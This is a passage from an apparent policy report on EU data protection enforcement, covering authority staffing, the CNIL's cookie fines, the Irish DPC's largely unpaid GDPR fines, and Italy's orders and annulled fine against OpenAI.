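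Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser and wanted tougher enforcement, also asked the authorities how many technical specialists worked on their investigations. In 2020 the total was 305 across the EU and Britain, counting vacant posts. Germany had 29 percent of them, and half of the national authorities had five or fewer. The figures are old, but they show how few people could examine a large technology company's systems two years after the GDPR took effect.

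Growth continued between 2020 and 2024, when all but one of the authorities got a larger budget and the increase exceeded 50 percent in 13 countries, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The newest EU-wide staff figures come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), where the national authorities coordinate their work. The table shows the number of full-time posts at some of the larger authorities.

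| Country | 2020 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (federal and state authorities) | 912 | 1,095 | 20% |
| Poland | 254 | 344 | 35% |
| France | 225 | 298 | 32% |
| Netherlands | 184 | 260 | 41% |
| Italy | 134 | 178 | 33% |
| Sweden | 89 | 140 | 57% |

The data protection authorities were still expanding six years after the GDPR took effect and eight years after its adoption. Even then, only five told the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that they had enough staff. Germany has by far the most staff, yet its authorities reported in the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) that they could do only basic processing of complaints and data breach notifications.

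Complaints explain much of the shortage. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed 70 officials from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states. These authorities must by law handle every complaint, even trivial ones, and some interviewees said that this left no capacity for investigations they would start themselves. An AI safety authority can expect few complaints and depends heavily on such investigations. Officials also told FRA that they struggled to compete with private employers for technical experts, and that public-service recruitment competitions tended to attract generalists. Hiring should be even harder for AI regulators, because frontier developers pay their researchers far more than most employers do.

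A larger budget does not automatically lead to more sanctions. The Dutch authority's budget rose by 62 percent in four years, yet it fined in only 0.03 percent of its cases, according to PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*. Slovakia's authority, whose budget rose by 6 percent, fined in 6.84 percent of cases. However, countries may count cases differently, and a large fine against one company can matter more than many small ones.

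### AI duties before the budget

Data protection authorities have meanwhile received other work, some of it from the AI Act. In 2023 the EDPB warned that resources were not growing as fast as responsibilities, and it listed the proposed AI Act among the laws that might add to those responsibilities. In June 2025 Ireland's authority said that it needed more money for its new tasks, including oversight under the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported this less than two months before the deadline for member states to appoint their AI authorities. When the EU adopted new procedures for cross-border GDPR cases, the Czech Republic complained more broadly that the growing duties under EU digital law were straining the authorities' staff.

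AI is also adding to authorities' existing data protection work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before, and linked the rise to people's use of AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, but staff still had to read them.

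These shortages affect frontier models only indirectly, because the AI Office hires its own staff. They matter more for the AI Act's other rules, which national authorities enforce, and for GDPR cases against AI companies. In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) set out plans for national authorities to share resources with the lead authority, which is based in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. This could help the few authorities that handle most cases against large technology companies, but the staff or money would have to come from other authorities, most of which say they have too little.

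## Websites after the GDPR took effect, and the French cookie fines

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, most data protection authorities were still hiring. For two and a half years, they imposed no major fine on a website for how it tracked visitors. Outsiders can observe some of this tracking, so websites offer the most direct evidence of what happens to compliance when enforcement starts slowly.

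A typical website relies on outside companies, or vendors, to sell its advertising space, count its visitors, host its videos and connect it to social media. Many vendors recognise visitors through cookies, which are small files stored in the browser. The GDPR treats the identifiers in these files as personal data. A site can reduce its legal risk by dropping vendors, or it can keep them and ask visitors for consent.

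Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy & Market Concentration*, counted the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018. Their software opened each homepage up to 14 times between two days before the GDPR deadline and early December. It connected through France so that sites would treat it as an EU visitor, and it never clicked on a consent banner. The average number of vendors per site fell by about 15 percent within a week of the deadline, but was back at its earlier level by the end of the year. The table gives estimates for the largest categories from a 2022 version of the paper.

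| Type of vendor | Average per site before the deadline | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% |
| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% |

About three quarters of the initial fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline, before any authority could have punished anyone. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut roughly twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine is a share of worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks as large a fine as one with many but gives up less by complying. If so, a high maximum fine deterred some companies even while the chance of paying it was unknown.

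### Did websites relax because no fines came?

The obvious explanation for the rebound is that websites feared fines in May, saw none and returned to their earlier practices. In the March 2020 version of their paper, Johnson and colleagues mention fading fear of penalties as one possibility, alongside ordinary growth in the industry. In the December 2020 version, they give it more weight and build a model in which a website weighs the revenue from its vendors against the expected penalty, and takes on more vendors as the perceived chance of a fine falls.

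A 2008 survey asked 4,835 people responsible for data processing how strict their national regulator was compared with others in the EU. Respondents in Germany and Sweden rated their regulators the strictest, and those in Bulgaria and Greece rated theirs the most lenient. Sites with visitors mainly from countries rated lenient returned to their old number of vendors by July, while sites with visitors mainly from countries rated strict did so only at the end of the year.

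The regression behind this finding is weak evidence that fear of enforcement faded. For each standard deviation of extra regulatory strictness, a site added 0.0043 fewer vendors a week, or about 0.11 fewer over the 26 weeks of the rebound, while the average site added about two. The result was significant at the 5 percent level, but a similar estimate in an early set of conference slides was significant only at the 10 percent level. Sites under stricter regulators had also cut slightly fewer vendors in the first place, so they had fewer to add back.

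In the 2022 version, Johnson and colleagues added a measure of how often people in each country searched for the GDPR on Google, and the estimate for regulatory strictness changed sign and was no longer statistically significant. Websites used fewer vendors when searches were more frequent, especially where the regulator was lenient. Perhaps website operators expected more complaints, and so more enforcement, while the law was in the news. But searches peaked at the deadline and then declined, and many other things may have followed the same pattern. The researchers also call both strictness and search frequency flawed proxies for what website operators expected.

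Industry growth explains part of the rebound in vendor use, which had risen by about 6 percent in the year before the deadline. If that growth had continued, it would account for about a fifth of the rebound, and sites at the end of 2018 would still have been using almost 3 percent fewer vendors than they would have without the GDPR. By December, sites had taken back only a third of the vendors they dropped in the first week. Most of the rebound came from sites adding vendors they had not used before, which fits new products or changing needs at least as well as a return to old habits.

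The timing also fits poorly with the theory that websites learned from the absence of fines. According to the March 2020 version, the average site added back 0.85 vendors in the second week alone, about 40 percent of what it had cut. No authority could have completed a case by then, so websites could learn very little from the absence of fines. Some sites had probably cut too many vendors in a last-minute panic and then added some back, although the December 2020 version argues that temporary compliance problems played little or no part.

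The study's main weakness is the lack of a clean control group. Foreign websites had to comply when they targeted Europeans, and some may have changed their pages for everyone. The closest substitute is to compare what the same sites showed to different visitors. Three months after the deadline, sites with a mostly European audience still loaded an average of about half a vendor fewer for EU visitors than before, but no fewer for American visitors. So the law was still having some effect in late summer, even without fines.

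It is safe to conclude that the deadline changed websites' behaviour quickly and that most of the visible change had reversed within about six months. Fading fear of enforcement probably contributed. The reduction in advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, lasted, and this also suggests that fear of enforcement mattered. The data can't show how much it contributed, or whether early fines would have prevented the rebound.

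### How an industry sets its own norms

While no authority enforced the rules, website operators worked out among themselves what compliance would look like. Johnson and colleagues report that most sites that asked for consent offered an "OK" button and put the means of refusal behind a "More Options" button. Many loaded cookies before the visitor had chosen anything. Authorities objected to both practices in reports that changed little. The British authority considered it unlawful to make refusing harder than accepting, and the Irish and Dutch authorities objected to loading cookies before the visitor had chosen, which was still widespread in 2019.

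Johnson and colleagues suggest that such norms last because an authority with few staff has to choose its targets, and a site that breaks both the law and the industry's norm is the easiest to single out. A site that breaks the law in the same way as everyone else is therefore fairly safe, like the illegally parked commuters in Kleiman's car park. Unlike the commuters, websites could also plausibly claim to be following accepted practice.

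Such norms also slow later enforcement, because an authority that has tolerated a practice for years will find it hard to suddenly fine companies for it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced a plan for cookies in June 2019, issued its final rules in October 2020 and gave websites until the end of March 2021 to adapt, almost three years after the GDPR deadline. AI developers had a similar but shorter period, the year before the Commission could enforce the AI Act.

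### The French route around the lead authority

The CNIL had already fined Google €50 million under the GDPR itself in January 2019, because the company had not properly informed Android users or obtained valid consent for personalised advertising. The CNIL could act because Google had no lead authority in the EU, as its Irish subsidiary did not yet make the relevant decisions. Google then gave the subsidiary that responsibility, and later GDPR cases of this kind went to the Irish regulator.

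The CNIL enforced its cookie rules under an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a site stores or reads most files on a visitor's device. The directive has no lead-authority system, so any national authority can enforce it against any company (Newman, 2026, *EU privacy rules spur platforms' behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says*). France had written the directive into Article 82 of its Data Protection Act, so the CNIL needed only to show that a company had placed cookies on devices in France.

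Cookie breaches are also easy to prove. CNIL's *Deliberation of restricted committee SAN-2020-012 of 7 December 2020* (2020) records that staff inspected google.fr online on 16 March 2020. Less than nine months later, CNIL fined Google €100 million. It fined Amazon €35 million the same day, a year after the first of several inspections described in Hunton Privacy Blog's *CNIL fines Google and Amazon 135 million euros for alleged cookie violations* (2020). Google's fine was about 0.26 percent of its Irish subsidiary's reported 2018 turnover alone.

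Google and Amazon had stopped placing cookies without consent in September 2020, three months before the CNIL fined them, according to Firstpost's *France's data privacy watchdog fines Google, Amazon 135 million euros*. They still failed to inform visitors properly, and the CNIL gave them three months to fix that. In January 2022 the CNIL announced further fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook. Taylor Wessing's *Cookies* (2022) adds that each company would owe another €100,000 for every day it failed to comply after three months.

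The CNIL treated smaller sites more gently. Its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) reports that after 125 online checks it issued 94 orders to comply, and closed them once the sites had corrected their practices. For the largest companies, it skipped this step and started higher up what responsive regulation calls the enforcement pyramid, because it thought they must have known the rules and could afford to follow them. Formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect on American paper mills, but the French orders came just after well-publicised fines, which probably made the threat behind them more credible.

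### Cookie practices before and after

The CNIL monitored the 1,000 most popular websites in France from January 2021 to August 2022 and counted the cookies that outside companies placed before the visitor made any choice. The share of sites with more than six of these cookies fell from 24 to 12 percent, and the share with none rose from 20 to 29 percent.

These are large changes, but the CNIL was measuring the success of its own policy and had no comparison group. Its data also start a month after the first Google and Amazon fines, so they miss any immediate response. A lower cookie count doesn't prove compliance, since some cookies need no consent and a single unlawful one is still a breach. In 2022, 71 percent of the sites still placed at least one third-party cookie before the visitor had accepted or refused.

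Independent measurements found a smaller effect in the same direction. Johnson and colleagues continued their scans and found that vendor use fell by about 3.6 percent in the four weeks around the CNIL's April 2021 deadline, with most of the drop in a single week. Only a small part of their sample is sites popular in France, so the effect on French sites may well have been larger. They did not estimate the effect of the December 2020 fines separately.

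Vendor use fell by a larger amount, 7.1 percent, between August and the end of October 2020. This coincided with a change in the industry's own norms. In August the advertising association IAB Europe retired its old system for passing on visitors' consent, and sites that adopted the new one had to review their vendors. Enforcement may also have contributed, because the CNIL published its final rules on 1 October. By March 2021 the average site had about 12.3 vendors, roughly as few as in the week after the GDPR deadline. This time the decline had taken more than a year, and it came when enforcement was becoming more likely.

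Visitors also changed their behaviour. Bertrand du Marais, a CNIL commissioner, told Newman that the share of people who refuse or manage cookies had roughly doubled since the 2020 guidelines, to around 40 percent, and then stayed fairly stable. He sees a clear turning point after the guidelines and the first sanctions. The two came so close together that surveys can't separate their effects, and a commissioner has an interest in crediting both. But many people will refuse cookies only if a site makes it easy, so the increase is some evidence that banners improved.

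### Later fines, and slower cases

The CNIL has kept fining companies over cookies. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million, partly for showing advertisements between Gmail messages without consent, and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. By Newman's figures, the CNIL's fines totalled €486.8 million that year, up from €55.2 million in 2024, and these two made up almost 98 percent of the 2025 total. It sanctioned 21 organisations that year for breaking the rules on trackers, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures*.

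*France fines Google, Shein record sums* (2025) reports that Google paid its first two cookie fines and said it had complied with the CNIL's earlier demands. The third fine was more than three times the first, but the penalties did not stop Google from breaking related rules. A company with Google's annual revenue, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, can afford to correct only what an order requires and wait for the next one. The CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices* records that the regulator closed its latest order against Google in September 2026, a year after issuing it.

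Some recent cases have taken much longer than the first ones. Lewis Silkin's *When the cookie crumbles* (2025) dates the start of the Shein investigation to August 2023. The CNIL fined the publisher of *Vanity Fair*'s French website in November 2025 after a complaint made in December 2019, according to its *Cookies placed without consent* (2025). The newest case concerns the mobile app of the retailer Fnac Darty. The CNIL inspected the company in March 2024 and fined it in October 2026, according to the CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*.

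| Company | Start of the case | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Inspection, March 2020 | €100 million, December 2020 | 9 months |
| Amazon | Inspection, December 2019 | €35 million, December 2020 | 1 year |
| Shein | Investigation, August 2023 | €150 million, September 2025 | 2 years |
| Fnac Darty | Inspection, March 2024 | €7 million, October 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| *Vanity Fair* publisher | Complaint, December 2019 | €750,000, November 2025 | 5 years 11 months |

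The cases differ in complexity, and the last one included an order to comply before the fine. Still, the CNIL has not always acted quickly, even though it did not have to go through the lead-authority system. It seems to have been fastest when it had made cookies a priority and picked a few very large targets.

Companies often changed their practices long before they had to pay. Shein updated its systems after the investigation began. Fnac Darty stopped using the tracking tool at the end of 2024, almost two years before its fine, according to *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026), an account by P·U·R·R, a French association that attended the hearing. The retailer said that asking for consent had caused serious technical and operational problems, but members of the sanctions committee pointed out that its sales had since risen. An inspection can therefore end a breach well before a fine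 does. But the company keeps whatever it earned before the inspection, and the fine may be too small or too late to take that away.

Newman reports that the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, would in many cases stop national authorities from enforcing cookie rules directly. Enforcement would then move largely to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for most of the large technology companies.

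## Ireland's Data Protection Commission: fines imposed and fines collected

By April 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed €4.04 billion in fines under the GDPR, more than all other European data protection authorities combined. It had collected about €20 million, or 0.5 percent, mainly because Irish law suspends a fine while the company appeals, and nearly every large technology company appeals. The collection rate therefore reflects how long companies can delay payment and is a poor guide to how much they will eventually pay.

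### How Ireland became the lead authority

A company's lead authority is the one in the country of its main EU establishment, so the company does not have to answer to about thirty authorities that might disagree. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, where low corporate tax had attracted many technology companies long before the GDPR. The DPC therefore became the lead authority for most of the industry.

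The other authorities can pass complaints to the DPC, but they can't take over a case if the DPC asserts its lead role. *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021), a report for the campaign group Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), found that 21 percent of complaints passed between authorities in the GDPR's first three years went to Ireland. Eight companies accounted for 87 percent of the cross-border complaints the DPC received, according to a later ICCL report, *5 years* (Ryan, 2023).

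### From inquiry to payment

The DPC opens an inquiry after a complaint or on its own initiative. After investigating, it sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects an objection, the EDPB, the authorities' joint board, settles the dispute with a binding decision, which the DPC must follow in its final ruling.

A company fined by the DPC has 28 days to appeal, to the Circuit Court for smaller fines and to the High Court for larger ones. The DPC cannot collect the fine until the appeal ends. Even if the company does not appeal, the DPC must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine before it can demand payment. The money goes to the Irish government, so collecting it adds nothing to the DPC's budget.

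Review by other European authorities caused hardly any of the delay in at least one case, TikTok's €530 million fine for letting staff in China access European users' data. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*, the DPC opened its inquiry in September 2021 and sent out its draft decision in February 2025, almost three and a half years later. The other authorities' review took only about ten weeks, and TikTok appealed within four weeks of the final decision.

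### Who has paid

The DPC's April 2026 table lists 35 fines. The DPC had collected 21 of them, or 60 percent by number and 0.5 percent by value. Those who paid include a credit union fined €5,000, two local councils, two parts of the Bank of Ireland and the national health service.

Only two large technology companies had paid their fines. Twitter paid €450,000 for reporting a data breach late, and Meta paid €17 million over its record-keeping. Meta's payment made up 85 percent of everything the DPC had collected. According to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech*, companies appealed the other 13 of the 15 decisions against large platforms. These appeals were holding up €4.02 billion in fines.

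The fines under appeal had often taken years to impose. The table below shows the time taken from the start of each inquiry, or from the complaint in LinkedIn's case. Some start dates come from the DPC's case numbers, which seem to contain the year and month of opening (e.g. IN-21-9-2 is the TikTok inquiry of September 2021).

| Company and fine | Start | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
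| WhatsApp, €225 million | December 2018 | August 2021 | 2 years 8 months |
| Meta, €1.2 billion | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
| TikTok, €530 million | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
| Meta, €390 million | May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| LinkedIn, €310 million | 2018 | October 2024 | about 6 years |
| Meta, €251 million | October 2018 | December 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
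| Google, €403 million | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Tinder, €11 million | January 2020 | October 2026 | 6 years 9 months |

The two newest decisions took the longest. The Google inquiry concerned the company's handling of location data between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*), so the fine came more than six years after that period ended. The Tinder inquiry concerned how the dating service answered users' requests for their data. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened it on its own initiative, so it could not attribute the delay in that case to a large number of complaints.

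### The appeals in 2026

Both companies went to court in November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026; *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026). By then the DPC's fines totaled about €4.5 billion, but companies had still paid barely €20 million of it, a little over 0.4 percent (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). If a regulator imposes large fines faster than the courts can deal with them, its collection rate will fall even if it wins every case.

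TikTok's appeal has gone furthest. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the DPC's findings that TikTok had broken the law. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a law firm's summary, explains that the court confirmed the DPC's right to impose a fine but put off deciding the amount, although some press reports said it had left the fine standing. A second judgment on the fines followed on 30 June. In July the court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice. Such references usually take well over a year, so TikTok is unlikely to pay before 2028.

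One part of the judgment could make vague duties much easier to enforce. TikTok argued that it only had to satisfy itself that its users' data would be safe in China. The court held that a duty to carry out an assessment requires an adequate one, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). The DPC only had to find a gap in TikTok's assessment and did not have to study Chinese law independently. The EU AI Act also relies on companies to assess their own risks. An Irish ruling does not bind the EU courts on that law, but if they reasoned the same way, the AI Office could win a case by showing that a developer's risk assessment was inadequate, without proving that the model was dangerous.

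LinkedIn's appeal has moved more slowly. Two years after the fine, the parties are still arguing over preliminary issues, which the Supreme Court has agreed to hear, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). Meta has gone to court over a draft decision that threatened it with a fine of up to €430 million. The case began in 2018, when one man complained that Facebook would not give him all his data. Meta lost its challenge in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). The DPC can now finish the case, and Meta can then appeal against the result.

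### Ireland's share of all GDPR fines

European authorities had imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in each of the last two years, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland imposed 57 percent of the €7.1 billion and eight of the ten largest fines. France came second with €1.1 billion, though that may include cookie fines under the ePrivacy rules. Ireland had collected almost nothing, so more than half of all GDPR fines by value were unpaid.

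Courts are slow outside Ireland too. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and a court there dismissed the company's appeal only in March 2025. At the time of DLA Piper's survey, Amazon was reportedly considering a further appeal. The French regulator has had more success with Google, which paid its first two cookie fines.

Very few complaints end in a fine. The DPC concluded 11,734 cases in 2025 and imposed four fines, a rate of about 0.03 percent, the same as the Dutch rate. The rate for complaints alone may be lower, because the TikTok fine came from an inquiry that the DPC started itself. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded that year, 163 ended in an amicable settlement. Across the EU, Ryan found only 28 fines in the public register of cross-border decisions for the GDPR's first four and a half years.

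These shares do not measure the chance that an authority sanctions a breach (p in the expected-penalty formula), because many complaints are trivial or mistaken. A settlement may give the person what they asked for, but it also spares the company a finding that it broke the law. Ryan argues that using settlements for repeat offenders, or for problems likely to affect many people, goes against the EDPB's guidelines.

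### Money or will?

The ICCL's reports make the best-known case that Ireland lacked the will to enforce the GDPR. Ryan and Toner compared Ireland with Spain, whose authority had a smaller budget in 2021 (€15.8 million against €19.1 million). Between May 2018 and May 2021, Spain sent out 41 draft decisions as lead authority and Ireland sent out four. By the end of that period, 98 percent of the 164 cases Ireland led were unresolved. In 2023, Ryan concluded that lack of funding did not seem to be the main cause.

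Money is a poor explanation given this comparison, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in productivity. Spain is not the lead regulator for any of the large technology companies that Ryan and Toner list, and a case against a small Spanish firm needs far less work than one against Facebook. The gap is also smaller if we count only final decisions after an investigation. Ryan counted ten such decisions for Spain and eight for Ireland by early 2023, although Spanish law may keep some decisions out of the register.

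Better evidence comes from the other authorities, which saw the same files and often wanted tougher action. By Ryan's count, the EDPB had overruled Ireland in 75 percent of its cross-border decisions after an investigation. It had overruled only one other country, once. The DPC imposed Meta's €1.2 billion fine, the largest in the GDPR's history, because the EDPB instructed it to.

The DPC has since become more willing to punish large companies. Between September 2024 and September 2026 it fined Meta, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google a total of almost €1.6 billion. Ten weeks passed between its draft TikTok decision and the final one, which suggests that it had no serious dispute with the other authorities. It also fought TikTok as far as the Supreme Court over whether data could keep flowing to China during the appeal. In April 2026 Niamh Sweeney, one of its three commissioners, said that finishing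 old cases was a priority (Newman 2026, *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*).

Yet the Google and Tinder cases still took more than six and a half years, so the DPC's willingness to act cannot be the whole explanation either. The DPC is probably also slow because it fears losing in court. The High Court set aside its orders against TikTok partly because it had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law. A regulator that expects companies to challenge every step has reason to read everything they submit, so a company with a large legal budget can slow a case by submitting many documents.

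In The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, the DPC points out that the law forbids it to collect a fine under appeal, that many of the appeals depended on a WhatsApp case before the EU's Court of Justice, and that it does not consider any of the fines uncollectable. This is a fair answer to the complaint about unpaid fines, but it does not explain why so many inquiries took four years or more. Irish legislators could address the complaint about unpaid fines by making companies pay first and refunding those that win their appeals.

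The EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 to shorten the inquiries. From April 2027, it will generally give the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in a cross-border case, plus up to 12 more if the case is complex. The TikTok draft took 41 months, so even the extended deadline would have saved more than a year. The regulation targets the right stage of the procedure, but it will not speed up the Irish courts, and companies may well use the deadlines as new grounds for appeal.

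### What the delay is worth to Meta

Meta's €1.2 billion fine for sending Europeans' data to the United States shows how much delay can reduce the effective cost of a penalty. The table gives the fine's expected cost to Meta, valued as of August 2020, when the inquiry began, for different payment dates and discount rates. It assumes that Meta knew then that this fine would come, that the fine had a 70 percent chance of surviving appeal, as in the earlier invented example, and that no interest builds up during the appeal.

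| Date of payment | Discount rate of 10 percent | Discount rate of 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, with the decision | €646 million | €455 million |
| August 2028 | €392 million | €141 million |
| August 2030 | €324 million | €90 million |

If Meta pays in August 2028, the years in court will have cut the expected penalty by 39 percent at the lower discount rate and by 69 percent at the higher one. The higher rate better fits a fast-growing AI developer. Meta also could not have been sure of a fine before the inquiry. With the earlier example's 30 percent chance of a sanction, the €392 million falls to about €118 million, a tenth of the official figure.

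The collection rate of 0.5 percent understates the chance of payment, and using it would value the fine at only about €6 million. Almost all the unpaid money is awaiting judgment, and companies have not won it back. The few rulings so far favour the regulators on whether companies broke the law, so 70 percent may even be too low an estimate of the chance that such a finding is upheld. The amounts are less certain until the EU's Court of Justice answers the questions in the TikTok case.

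### Orders and changes in practice

An appeal automatically suspends a fine but not an order to change a practice, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains. The company has to persuade a judge to suspend an order. Orders can therefore take effect much sooner than fines, and they may also cost more. The DPC gave TikTok six months to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR or stop them. TikTok told the court that this would cost billions and permanently damage its business, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. Companies tend to exaggerate such costs in court, but even €1 billion would be almost twice the fine.

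The High Court suspended the order in November 2025, on condition that TikTok pursue its appeal quickly and tell its users about the DPC's decision. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension in April 2026. The June judgment then sent the order back to the DPC to reconsider, so TikTok can keep transferring data in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). More than a year after the decision, neither the fine nor the order had taken effect.

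The decision that fined Meta €1.2 billion also ordered it to suspend its data transfers to the United States within five months. Before the deadline, the EU approved a new legal framework for such transfers, so Meta could continue them. A regulator's most powerful order can thus lose its force when governments resolve the underlying dispute.

Companies have nevertheless changed some practices while inquiries were under way. TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy did not mention that staff in China could access users' data, but the company disclosed this in its December 2022 policy, more than two years before the fine. The inquiry had been open for 15 months when the policy changed and probably contributed to the change, though TikTok also faced political pressure over China.

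The DPC has obtained other changes without a fine. McCann FitzGerald reports that Meta and LinkedIn had to use less of Europeans' data to train generative AI, explain that training more clearly and protect users under 18. The DPC has not approved either company's use of the data. In 2025 the DPC also reviewed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, before it launched in the EU. The DPC examined OpenAI's data protection assessment, asked for a technical demonstration and secured clearer information for users. OpenAI wanted to launch without a dispute, which gave it a reason to cooperate that did not depend on fines.

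Such supervision depends on companies answering honestly. In April 2025 TikTok told the DPC that it had stored some European data on servers in China, which contradicted its evidence in the original inquiry. The DPC opened a second inquiry that July and this time inspected TikTok's offices.

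## ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview AI: early sanctions against AI companies

A data protection authority can fine an AI company or order it to stop using people's data. Italy's authority, the Garante, has tried both against OpenAI. The order took ChatGPT offline in Italy within days and led OpenAI to make changes within weeks. The Garante took 19 months to impose a €15 million fine, which a court then annulled. Neither method has had much effect on Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has ignored about €100 million in European fines and says it does not operate in the EU.

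### The emergency order against ChatGPT

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It therefore had no lead authority, and any national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users and started talking to the authority. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered a list of changes, and by the end of the month ChatGPT was available in Italy again. Most of these dates come from the judgment in OpenAI's later appeal, Tribunale di Roma (2026).

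Within those weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and added an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, France and several German states were also opening investigations, so OpenAI had to consider that the ban might spread.

The order was less effective in making OpenAI run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, a requirement that had little to do with the product. The Garante later found that the company had not run the campaign, and made this one of the grounds for its fine. By then ChatGPT had been back for more than a year, and the Garante had given up its best means of pressure. It would probably have done better to keep the ban until OpenAI had met every condition.

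### How the fine came to nothing

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided on the fine on 2 November, but did not announce it until December. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without a proper legal basis, told users too little, and failed to check their ages or report the March 2023 leak. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign.

The Rome court suspended OpenAI's €15 million fine only on condition that the company provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount, whereas in Ireland an appeal suspends a fine automatically. A guarantee protects the state if a company later cannot or will not pay, but it does little to discourage delay. If the guarantee cost 1 percent a year (an assumed figure), OpenAI would have paid about €125,000 for the ten months it was in place.

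On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. Ireland's DPC recognised the subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante had sent Ireland the part of the case it considered ongoing and kept the breaches it considered finished.

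The court rejected this division. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the EDPB, the authorities' joint board, which says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. It added that the Garante's approach would force judges to examine the breaches before knowing which authority could rule on them. Other authorities with OpenAI cases had already sent their files to Dublin.

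On this reasoning, the Garante would have kept its power to fine OpenAI if it had decided within ten and a half months of the emergency order. The expected-penalty formula treats the chance of surviving an appeal and the time until payment as separate inputs, but here the delay caused the fine to fail on appeal. A company can change its legal structure while a case is pending. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the court made no finding about why OpenAI set up the subsidiary when it did.

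Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can now punish the original breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the Irish DPC may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI's Irish establishment existed, which would leave an "enforcement vacuum". The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the DPC will take up the case. That seems the more natural reading of the EDPB opinion, since there would be little point in transferring a case to an authority that cannot decide it. But nobody has tested the question, and the DPC has been slow in the past, so OpenAI has little reason to worry about a quick decision.

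The Garante spent almost three years on the case and obtained neither money nor a ruling on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. That month it was still waiting for the court's reasoning before considering an appeal. The damage extends beyond Italy, because this was the only GDPR fine over the launch of a generative AI service. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, an official from another country said after the Italian fine that their authority's decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon, but none had appeared by March 2026.

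Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The court largely upheld the findings of a breach, so the regulator can reconsider the penalty. The earlier examples use a 70 percent chance of surviving appeal. After these two rulings, that looks optimistic for the fine, even if most findings of a breach hold up.

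### Orders against DeepSeek and X

In January 2025 the Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot millions of people had downloaded within days. The Garante had asked how the company handled personal data, and DeepSeek replied on 30 January that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it (Garante, 2025). The same day, the regulator banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It also asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*.

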